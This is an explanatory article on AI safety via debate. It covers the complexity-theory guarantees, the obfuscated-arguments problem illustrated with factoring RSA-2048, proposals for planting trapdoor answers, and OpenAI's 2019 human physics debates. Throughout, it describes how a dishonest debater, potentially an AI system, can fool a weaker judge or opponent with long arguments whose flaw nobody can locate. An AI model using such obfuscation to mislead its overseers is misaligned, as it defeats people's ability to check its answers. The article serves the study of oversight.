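# Obfuscated arguments: when an honest expert of limited power cannot find the flaw in a false argument

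## Why the first guarantees assumed experts of unlimited power

In computer science and AI research, debate is a procedure that lets a judge settle a hard question by watching two parties with more knowledge or computing power argue about it. Alice makes a claim and defends it, and Bob challenges it. Either of them may be the honest one. The judge relies on their rivalry, because if Alice lies, Bob gains by exposing the lie.

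Researchers have proved several theorems about when debate works, and the early ones gave the honest party unlimited computing power. No real expert, human or machine, has that. The difference matters because of obfuscated arguments, which reach a false conclusion through a flaw that neither party can feasibly find, even if both know it exists. It is hard to see how such an argument beats an honest expert without first understanding the original guarantees, especially the step that relies on unlimited power.

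### Provers, judges and feasible computation

The guarantees come from the theory of interactive proofs, which dates from 1985. An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover, who has great computing power but may lie, and a verifier, or judge, who has little power and must decide whether to believe the prover. A good protocol, or set of rules for the conversation, is complete, meaning that the judge accepts a true claim when the prover defends it honestly, and sound, meaning that the judge rejects a false claim whatever the prover does.

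*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies both definitions to debate, with a probability threshold for each. If the claim is true, an honest Alice must persuade the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, an honest Bob must keep the probability that the judge accepts it at or below s, whatever Alice does. The threshold c is above one half and s is below it. A fixed gap between them is enough, because the judge can reduce the chance of error by repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome.

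With a single prover, the judge alone must guard against false claims, typically by asking random questions that a liar cannot prepare for. In a debate, the judge relies on Bob to show what is wrong with a false claim, so soundness depends on Bob's ability to do so.

Ability needs a measure. Complexity theorists count a computation as feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of the input, such as n² or n³, and they call this polynomial time. A method that takes n² steps deals with an input of length 100 in 10,000 steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is beyond any computer. Three classes of yes-or-no problems matter for debate:

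- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as deciding whether a given number is prime.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the question whether a large sudoku has a solution, the filled-in grid is such a proof.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

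Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE (Mennicke, 2025, *Polynomial Space and Games*). A limit on memory is looser than the same limit on time because a machine can reuse memory. With 100 bits, it can count to 2¹⁰⁰ and so run for about 10³⁰ steps. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though nearly every complexity theorist believes it is.

### The debate game of 2018

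Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. A judge who has followed the exchange picks the winner, and the other agent loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A complete justification of either answer would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single path through it, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather in February. If both debaters make the best available point at each turn, the end of that path is evidence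 about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this with the game of Go, where a novice cannot say which opening move is best but can count the score at the end of a game between two masters.

All of this depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", which is that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper treats whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

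To see how far such a judge could get in principle, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time, reads the question and the statements, and outputs true or false. Without any debate, H can decide the problems in P. If Alice may offer one supporting statement x, the answer is "yes" exactly when there is an x that H accepts, which is the definition of NP. If Bob may reply with a statement y, the answer is "yes" exactly when there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". The paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves the problem in a debate whose number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question. The proof takes only a few lines, because a textbook result shows that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as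 such an alternating chain followed by a condition that is easy to check.

### Three variables, move by move

A small case shows how the theorem works. A quantified Boolean formula is a statement about variables that can each be 1 (true) or 0 (false), with "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) in front of each variable. Barbosa (2018), in *Other PSPACE-complete problems*, a set of lecture notes, uses this one:

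∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ : (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

Alice claims the formula is true. She chooses the values of the "there is" variables, x₁ and x₃, and Bob chooses the value of x₂. They choose in the order the variables appear. Alice wins if all three brackets are true.

Alice moves first. If she sets x₁ to 0, Bob can set x₂ to 0, which makes the bracket (x₁ or x₂) false, and she loses. So she sets x₁ to 1, which makes that bracket true whatever Bob does.

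Bob now sets x₂. If he picks 0, the last bracket is true, and the middle bracket (x₂ or x₃) is true only if x₃ is 1. If he picks 1, the middle bracket is true, and the last bracket is true only if x₃ is 0.

Alice finishes by setting x₃ to the opposite of Bob's choice, which makes all three brackets true. The judge puts the three values into the formula, checks the brackets and declares Alice the winner.

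The claim becomes false if the last bracket is replaced with (x₂ or not x₃). Bob sets x₂ to 0, and Alice then needs x₃ to be 1 for one bracket and 0 for another, so she loses whatever she chose at the start. In general, Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true, and Bob can force one exactly when it is false. The judge can learn which it is by substituting the values, without needing any strategy.

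Choosing a move is the step that needs unlimited power. To know that x₁ = 1 wins and x₁ = 0 loses, Alice had to follow both options through to the end of the game. The game has eight possible endings with three variables and about 10³⁰ with a hundred, while the judge still has only a hundred values to substitute. A general shortcut is unlikely, because Mennicke proves that deciding who can force a win is PSPACE-complete, which means that a feasible method for it would give a feasible method for every problem in PSPACE.

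Bob is in the same position. If a formula with a hundred variables is false, a refuting line of play exists, and the theorem assumes Bob finds it. But if he cannot search 10³⁰ endings, he may pick the wrong value for some variable and lose to a false claim, even though the judge is honest and applies the rules correctly.

Irving and colleagues openly assumed experts of unlimited power because they wanted to know whether weak human supervision by itself limits what people can get out of much stronger systems. They removed every other constraint, leaving a model in which "the only limitation is the supervision signal". They described the result as an analogy, did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and named the unlimited agents among the simplifications that later theory should refine.

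The assumption also came from the study of interactive proofs, where assuming an all-powerful prover is cautious because a judge whom even an all-powerful liar cannot fool is also safe from weaker liars. But assuming that the honest expert has unlimited power weakens the guarantee, because proving that such an expert wins does not show that a weaker one would.

The paper's one experiment came close to the ideal of experts with unlimited power because the game was tiny. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one it had committed to in advance. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the programs took turns revealing. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and it sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the images after debate. Each program chose its pixels by simulating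 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, which is a fair approximation to optimal play in a six-move game. The result therefore supports the theory only for debates in which good moves are easy to find.

### Splitting a claim into smaller ones

Most arguments look like claims that rest on other claims, not like formulas, and recursive debate is the version of debate that fits them. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, and Alice splits that one. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check.

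Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks out a false one, and she must split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True counts | Bob picks |
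|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four splits, Alice is defending the claim that 15 is prime. The judge, who until now has done nothing harder than addition, divides 15 by 3 and sees that the claim is false. Doubling the range adds only one split. For all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the judge would follow 200 splits and test a single number at the end.

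Bob needs a lot of computing power because at each split he has to know which half contains the false count. For numbers of up to n binary digits, the fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps. With 200 digits, Bob needs about 10³⁰ steps before he can confidently identify the false half.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a recursive debate in ordinary language. One AI system submits a large software change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The submitter defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The submitter cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live software uses a different version of the library. A person can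 look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code. Here too, the reviewer has to know which claim to dispute at every level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the model of competing provers with unlimited power back to work in complexity theory from 1981 and 1997, and call the assumption too strong for debates between AI systems.

### Human judgement as a black box

In the software case the debate ends in a fact that anyone can look up, but debates often end in a matter of judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. A passage is correct if competent people would judge it so, but having people read every passage of every draft would cost far too much.

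To bring such questions into the mathematics, they and others use a human-judgement oracle. An oracle is a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step, without showing how it reached the answer. The plan for drafting or checking the contract is the computation, and each small question that only a person can settle ("is this passage acceptable?") is one query. The debaters may also consult the oracle, which represents a trained system's ability to predict what people would say. When the judge consults it, an actual person has to answer, so only the judge's queries take human time.

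This line of research uses two provers because of the oracle. Adi Shamir proved that a single prover of unlimited power can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. But his proof turns the computation into algebra, which requires a full description of every step, and an oracle is a black box with no such description. A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone may consult an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that the debate theorem relativizes and Shamir's does not. They also give the intuition behind a later impossibility proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the answer depends on every oracle reply being right, a judge who faces a single prover has to check them all. With two debaters, Alice can list the replies and Bob can dispute one, so the judge only has to ask the oracle about that one.

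This case for a second debater has limits. Chen and colleagues construct single-prover protocols for computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's replies change, so a judge can check only a sample of the replies. They suspect that many questions of human judgement are of this kind or can be made so, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority view. They also doubt debate's premises that the two systems have equal ability and that at least one is truthful. Their protocols give no guarantee, however, when a conclusion depends on every human answer, and in those cases an opponent who can point to the bad answer is still useful.

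### How little the judge has to read

If human time is the scarce resource, it matters how much of a debate the judge must look at. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to decide correctly.

The paper's basic protocol concerns a problem that a circuit can solve. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the list or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge then reads Bob's choice of gate and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks that step. The paper calls this cross-examination, a term that debate researchers also use for questioning a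 separate copy of a debater. Naming one gate among m takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in all, or 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates.

The same method reduces how much the judge must read in the PSPACE debates of 2018. Alice and Bob first play the ordinary game. Then Alice writes out the full computation of the program H on everything they have said, and Bob points to one step for the judge to check, so the judge doesn't have to run H. The paper uses this to prove its main theorem, that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with an added hint of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of a given length.

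No judge can manage with many fewer queries. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2ᵏ different positions in the input over all possible runs. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge therefore needs at least log₂ n queries. Letting the judge choose at random reduces the number of queries by no more than about three.

The paper's practical estimate is around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem is. That is the minimum, since log₂ of a million is just under 20. The number of queries depends on the size of H. If H needed a circuit of a trillion gates, the judge would read 43 bits, which is still very little for a problem that may be beyond every computer on earth.

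But this paper also defines the debaters as all-powerful. The assumption matters little when a modest circuit settles the question, because Alice can fill in the gates and Bob can check them by ordinary computation. For PSPACE as a whole, they must first play the long game well, and finding the right moves takes as much computation as it did in 2018, although the judge now has less to do. The paper's open problems include whether the logarithmic count would still hold if the debaters were computationally bounded.

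Irving and colleagues identified part of the difficulty in 2018. They warned that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute, and they noted that self-play, in which a system debates a copy of itself, makes the two equally strong. But if a lie is easy to construct and takes more computation to expose than either copy can do, the dishonest copy wins even though a refutation exists. This leaves open what a judge can learn from a debate when the honest side can do only feasible computation.

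## The factoring example: both sides know there is an error and neither can find it

An honest debater with limited computing power can lose to an argument he knows is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, a 2020 post about debates they ran between people, illustrates this with factoring. It is easy to prove that a large number is composite, meaning that it is the product of smaller whole numbers, but apparently very hard to find those numbers.

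### Proving that 8051 is composite

Fermat's little theorem can be used to prove that a number is composite. If p is a prime other than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1, so an odd number that leaves any other remainder is not prime. For 8051, the power is 2⁸⁰⁵⁰, which has 2,424 digits, but a computer never has to write it out. It starts from 2, squares and sometimes doubles, and after each step keeps only the remainder on division by 8051. Twelve squarings and eight doublings give 2274. Since that is not 1, 8051 is composite. The calculation does not reveal its factors, which are 83 and 97.

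A few composite numbers pass this test, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a stricter version, the Miller–Rabin test, when they retell the example. On a 2,048-bit number, such a test takes a few thousand multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. Nobody knows a feasible way to factor the product of two large random primes, and RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody finds one.

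### Splitting the range

Suppose Alice claims that 8051 is prime. She and Bob have both run a primality test, so they know the claim is false. A composite number always has a factor between 2 and its square root, which for 8051 is just under 90, so Alice can defend her claim by asserting that nothing from 2 to 89 divides 8051. She splits this into two subclaims, that there is no factor from 2 to 45 and that there is none from 46 to 89. The split is valid, because if both subclaims were true, 8051 would be prime. Bob knows that one of them is false, but the test does not tell him which, so he guesses.

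If Bob picks 46 to 89, Alice splits that range into 46 to 67 and 68 to 89, and he has to guess again. Seven right guesses in a row lead to the claim that 83 is not a factor, which the judge refutes with one division. After a single wrong guess, everything Alice still has to defend is true. If Bob starts with 2 to 45, the debate may end on the claim that 31 does not divide 8051. The judge divides, gets a remainder of 22 and decides that Alice wins. If Bob flips a coin at every split, his chance of winning is 1 in 128.

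With a number this small, Bob does not need to guess. He can try the primes in order and reach 83 at the twenty-third division, or he can notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Neither method is feasible for RSA-2048, the number that Barnes and Christiano use. It is a published challenge number with 617 decimal digits (2,048 bits), and it is the product of two primes that nobody has announced. Its square root is close to 2¹⁰²⁴, so Alice can halve the range up to 1,024 times before she has to defend a statement about a single number. If Bob chose between the halves by flipping a coin, he would reach the factor with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10³⁰⁸.

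Alice has to choose carefully where she cuts the range, because people who build such numbers normally multiply two primes of the same length. The smaller prime then lies in the upper half of the range, so if she cut in the middle, Bob would know which half to choose on his first move. The dishonest debater in Barnes and Christiano's version therefore cuts at a point X chosen so that, as far as the debaters know, a factor is equally likely to lie below or above it. Choosing X takes almost no work and doesn't require knowing the factors.

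### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false and the following also holds:

- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a debater who works through it in any naive way is unlikely to hit a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the most the honest one can say is that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

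The factoring argument fits the definition exactly, with one false statement among as many as 2¹⁰²⁴.

The same construction works without prime numbers, at least in theory. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. If A is false, the flaw is in "A". If A is true, the flaw is in "if A, then F", since a true statement cannot imply a false one. If Bob disputes "A", Alice picks another statement B that both consider 50% likely, and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A", which together imply A. When A is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, and which one depends on B. She can split "if A, then F" the same way. After k rounds there are 2ᵏ statements, more than a million for k = 20, and exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the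 false one.

The recipe needs many statements that Bob has no opinion about, and a real expert may know enough to see how some of them are connected. Barnes later accepted this in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about a protocol in which Bob estimates probabilities. She wrote that the recipe may well fail for arbitrary claims under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know.

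### Two debates that look almost the same

If the judge decides that Bob loses unless he can show where the flaw is, Alice wins with the flawed factoring argument. If the judge instead decides that Alice loses whenever Bob is confident that there is a flaw somewhere, the rule can give the wrong result when Alice is honest.

Alice now claims, correctly, that RSA-2048 is composite. Her evidence is the result of a primality test, and she supports the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it calls a number composite. A dishonest Bob replies that he knows one of the steps is wrong but cannot say which, just as an honest Bob did about the two ranges of numbers. However far Alice expands either argument, the debate ends at a statement that she calls true and Bob calls very probably true.

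Barnes and Christiano describe the two situations as almost symmetrical. In both, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument, and another who says it is too high for that. The last step the judge checks is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. The debate itself gives the judge no other way to tell the two apart, and for RSA-2048 this difference would practically never show.

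A judge who trusts long arguments in which nobody can point to an error will accept false claims, so soundness fails, while a judge who distrusts them will reject true claims, so completeness fails. In her 2025 comments, Barnes said she had always thought of this as a completeness problem, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Both arguments in the factoring example are conjunctive, meaning that they fail if any one step fails. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls conjunctive argument a classic debate strategy. But every mathematical proof has the same form, so a judge who refused to hear long conjunctive arguments would also have to refuse long proofs.

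For the symmetry to hold, Barnes and Christiano also require that Alice, when she is honest, cannot convince the judge that Bob would be able to find a mistake in her proof if there were one. This claim may be false, or she may not know whether it is true. She may also know it from long experience with similar problems, which she cannot convey in a debate.

### What limited debaters can establish

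If checking one step doesn't help the judge, the judge would have to check enough of the honest argument to be confident that it contains no error before reliably telling the two arguments apart. Barnes and Christiano point out that a judge who can do this does not need a clever debate, because both sides could write out their whole arguments and a checker, such as a model trained to imitate a human judge, could read them for mistakes.

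Recursion was supposed to avoid the work of checking the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, calculate how much work it would save in a simple case. Suppose Alice's reasoning has t steps, and each takes t smaller steps to justify to a human. The full argument then has t² steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes down her t steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice justifies only that one, for a total of 2t steps. With t = 1,000, the debaters write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if neither knows which of the thousand steps is false, Bob has to go through the justification of every one, which again takes a million steps.

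Barnes and Christiano state their conclusion in terms of a complexity class called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited power and sends Arthur a single written proof. Arthur, who has polynomial time and can use randomness, accepts or rejects it. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if some proof makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3 when the answer is "yes", and no proof makes him accept with probability above 1/3 when the answer is "no". MA is essentially NP with a checker who can use randomness and may sometimes be wrong. It contains all of NP and lies inside PSPACE.

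They claim that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with an argument short enough for a debater to write out in full. They had hoped for much more. The 2018 theorem covers PSPACE, and they had used cross-examination to extend it to NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially long.

They offer the claim as an analogy and do not prove it. They also make an exception for arguments whose conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong, because a random check then has a fair chance of finding a flaw.

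The limit matters because Barnes and Christiano think experts often cannot back up what they know with a short argument. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in any reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Her own reasoning is compact because it uses concepts she may have learned to trust through experience.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described a case with the same structure as the factoring argument. An AI system relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system could state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to dispute one of the figures. But an efficient system will not have kept those records, so neither debater knows which half to dispute.

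### Whether the judge could learn to discount such arguments

Barnes and Christiano do not believe that the factoring argument would defeat an actual debate, because it looks nothing like the honest argument it competes with. A judge could learn that factoring is hard and that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier. Bob's failure to find an error in the proof would then count against him, but his failure to find a factor would not. Barnes told Filan that the proof is fairly short and that finding a mistake in it would be far easier than finding the factors. Requiring both sides to write everything down would also settle this particular debate, since Alice could never write a statement for each of 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers.

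The example therefore shows that an honest debater can get stuck in this way, but its numbers don't show how often a judge would be fooled. Barnes and Christiano base the worry on their physics debates, where dishonest arguments were much harder to tell from honest ones. Barnes explained to Filan that she might notice a needlessly complicated argument in a debate about mechanics, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges similarly don't know what a reasonable argument looks like in most subjects.

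Barnes wrote in 2025 comments that the two arguments differ in what the debaters know. The debaters have mathematical concepts that let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but nothing comparable for seeing whether a range of numbers contains a factor. A protocol that could detect whether the debaters would know where to look if there were a flaw would let the judge trust honest long conjunctive arguments. She named such a protocol as one of the two main hopes for dealing with the problem, the other being that obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare in practice.

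A discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives some reason to hope that obfuscated arguments are rare, because a dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over a great many steps, which may be difficult in most subjects. According to one reply, milder cases are common. For instance, someone asked for the best example of something may give an answer while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. In such cases the judge can give one side more computing power and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work for factoring, because there is almost no intermediate stage between having no factor and having one, so Bob would still have no factor if his computing budget were doubled.

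### Planting an answer

The 2024 post also proposes a way for Bob to win without finding the flaw. When Alice says that a range contains no factor, she implicitly claims to know this, but she does not. Bob may be able to expose her ignorance by challenging her with a related problem whose answer he has planted.

Suppose they are arguing about 8051 again. Bob multiplies two primes, 71 and 113, and gives the product, 8023, to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy behaves as Alice did, it will assert that 8023 has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. Bob may now move the debate to 8023. Since he knows its factors, he can choose the range containing 71 at every split until the judge divides 8023 by 71 and gets 113. For a number the size of RSA-2048, he would need two primes of about 300 digits each, which a computer can find quickly.

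The copy could also say that it doesn't know, in which case the proposed rules require Bob to go back to choosing among Alice's original statements. The method therefore works only if a copy that admits ignorance about the planted question would have admitted it about the real one, so Brown-Cohen and Irving set two conditions. Bob must be able to produce a related question together with its hidden answer, which they call a trapdoor, and Alice must be unable to tell such questions from the ones that come up in the debate. If Bob's way of choosing primes differs slightly from the original, she might recognise the planted number and claim ignorance only about that one.

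One reader objected that Alice might know the factors of the disputed number, in which case a copy of her would notice that it did not know the factors of Bob's number and behave differently. The authors conceded that the proposal needs some argument that the two problems are related in difficulty, so that "I don't know" on one counts as evidence about the other. They did not know how to formalise this in a plausibly useful way.

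Planting is also impossible for some problems. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a scrambled string, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string. Suppose a question supplies a string x and asks for a string w such that x and w together hash to some fixed value. Bob cannot plant an answer, because finding even one suitable pair is too hard for him. But if the question also supplies the target value, Bob can pick x and w at random, hash them together, and give Alice x and the result. She cannot tell that he chose the answer first.

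Brown-Cohen and Irving tentatively suggest that Bob needs some freedom in choosing the output. The same freedom lets people plant solutions in other hard puzzles. For example, they can hide a group of mutually connected members in a network by adding the missing links.

They also considered requiring that, for every question of the form "is there a w that passes this check?", the opposite question, "is there a w that fails it?", come up about as often. Bob could then always plant an answer by picking x and w however he liked, seeing whether w passed, and asking whichever question has w as its answer. But one of the two questions may be far harder than the other. It is easy to tell whether a map has a route of at most k miles between two towns. The opposite question is whether there is a route longer than k miles that never visits a town twice, and a feasible method for answering that would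 give a feasible method for every problem in NP. The condition would require debaters with limited computing power to solve problems that are, as far as anyone knows, beyond them.

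## Human debates on physics questions, where the problem was found

Barnes and Christiano's worry about obfuscated arguments came from watching people debate. In the second half of 2019, a team at the AI company OpenAI tested whether laypeople could get correct answers from experts by having two of them argue. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* why they studied people. Someone who hires a physicist and pays for answers that look good to a layperson will get lazy and incorrect answers. Training an AI system on the verdicts of people who know less than it does creates the same incentive. Rules that fix the incentive for physicists might also fix it for AI systems, and if no rules work for people, probably none will work for systems with superhuman expertise.

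### Who debated, who judged and what about

Each debate had two debaters who understood the question well and a judge who did not. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other argued for a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

Barnes and colleagues first planned a more conventional experiment. Debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the judges' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing or only a single explanation. But the workers rushed, and the debates still failed when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team dropped the statistical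 comparison and began changing the rules after each failure.

When Barnes and Christiano later returned to paid judges, they accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges were careful but did not know the subject. Debaters could also ask a third person what the wording of a question meant. This person knew about as much physics as a judge and did not see the debate.

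Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and that no single insight would settle. They had trouble with one about slinkies, because videos showed clearly what a slinky does but nobody on the team could explain why.

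One favourite question was about three icebergs, each floating in a bath full to the brim. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second some unfrozen water and the third a railway spike. What happens to the water levels when the icebergs melt? The book's answer is that the first two baths stay full and the level in the third falls. A floating iceberg displaces its own weight of water, and its meltwater weighs the same, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the iceberg took up below the surface. While the ice holds the spike up, the spike displaces its own weight of water, but once it sinks it displaces only its own volume, which is much less.

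Readers get confused even when they have the answer. In the physics forum thread *Icebergs in Baths*, neorich argued that the water level in the first bath must fall because the air in the bubble has weight and then escapes. Others replied that this would be right if the air were highly compressed, but that a bubble as dense as the surrounding air makes no difference. Barnes and Christiano also used problems about a circular train track and a ball on a string.

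### How the rules grew

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater often avoided the point. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Debaters repeated the most appealing parts of their arguments, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

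The team responded with a form of recursive debate in rounds. Both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then write objections to each other's claims. Each debater accepts or contests the objections. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Barnes explained to Filan that better readers would not have solved the problem. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, even a perfectly attentive layperson doesn't know which of them to investigate. The physicists do know, and the rounds of debate use that knowledge.

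A debater can mislead without making a false claim. Alice could make several true statements that together suggested a wrong answer, often by breaking the problem down in an unhelpful way. Bob had to choose one of them to dispute, and none was false. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. They call this meta-debate. Bob can choose this question and explain why Alice's statements don't support her answer.

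Debaters at first defended claims as true, but some claims are hard to classify as true or false. For example, it is unclear whether "the king of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king. Debaters therefore switched to giving competing answers to a question, and the judge decided which answer was better.

Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the bath overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but this doesn't make the bath overflow, because the air had also been taking up space below the waterline. The bath would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't. The debater could choose whichever meaning suited the objection,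 and the 250-character limit left the opponent little room to explain the trick.

The team introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. The organisers save a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked. If it answers "just the ice", Bob disputes the step from greater displacement to an overflowing bath. If it answers "the ice and the air", he disputes the claim that displacement increases. He can ask about ten times, and if the answers differ, he can show the judge the contradiction.

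Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many possibilities. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, came up with the idea of questioning a copy of the opponent. Since nobody can copy a person, the team devised two substitutes to use in human debates. A debater who got an unexpected answer could take the debate back to the point where the opponent had first used the term in question. Alternatively, the opponent's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that point, could answer the question.

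Debates could also go in circles if chance decided who chose the next topic, because the dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever he got the choice. The debate would then never reach anything the judge could settle, which would give him a draw, and Barnes told Filan that a method which kept producing draws would be unusable. The team therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic. If neither debater accepts the deduction, the debate ends, and if both do, the organisers pick one at random. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept several deductions and win back all the points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points without finding a mistake.

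Probabilities needed a different way of scoring. Suppose Bob says, correctly, that something has a 98% chance of being true, and Alice says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Under the logarithmic version, Alice scores about 0.02 points more than Bob on each of the 98 questions she would have won and about 5.3 points fewer on each of the other two, so she finishes more than 8 points behind over the 100 questions.

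An honest debater may also know that two claims cannot both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a 50% chance doesn't express this, because both could still be true. Under the final rules, debaters answered each of Alice's questions assuming that her previous answers were right. Bob could then give the first claim a 50% chance, and the second no chance if the first was true, which conveyed that at least one was false without saying which.

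### An error that nobody could point to

Most of these repairs depend on the honest debater knowing what is wrong, but sometimes she doesn't. During the 2019 experiments, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts out of two pipes. She believed that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that fluid flowing faster at the same height has lower pressure. She could then argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake, even though she had written the argument herself.

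Cross-examination doesn't help in such a case because it catches debaters who change their story, and Alice doesn't need to change hers if she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Paying to choose the topic doesn't help Bob if he can only guess which one to choose.

The perpetual motion argument is short, and a judge might well have found it more convincing. But Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to rule on one small claim, because comparing two whole arguments gets harder as judges understand less of the subject.

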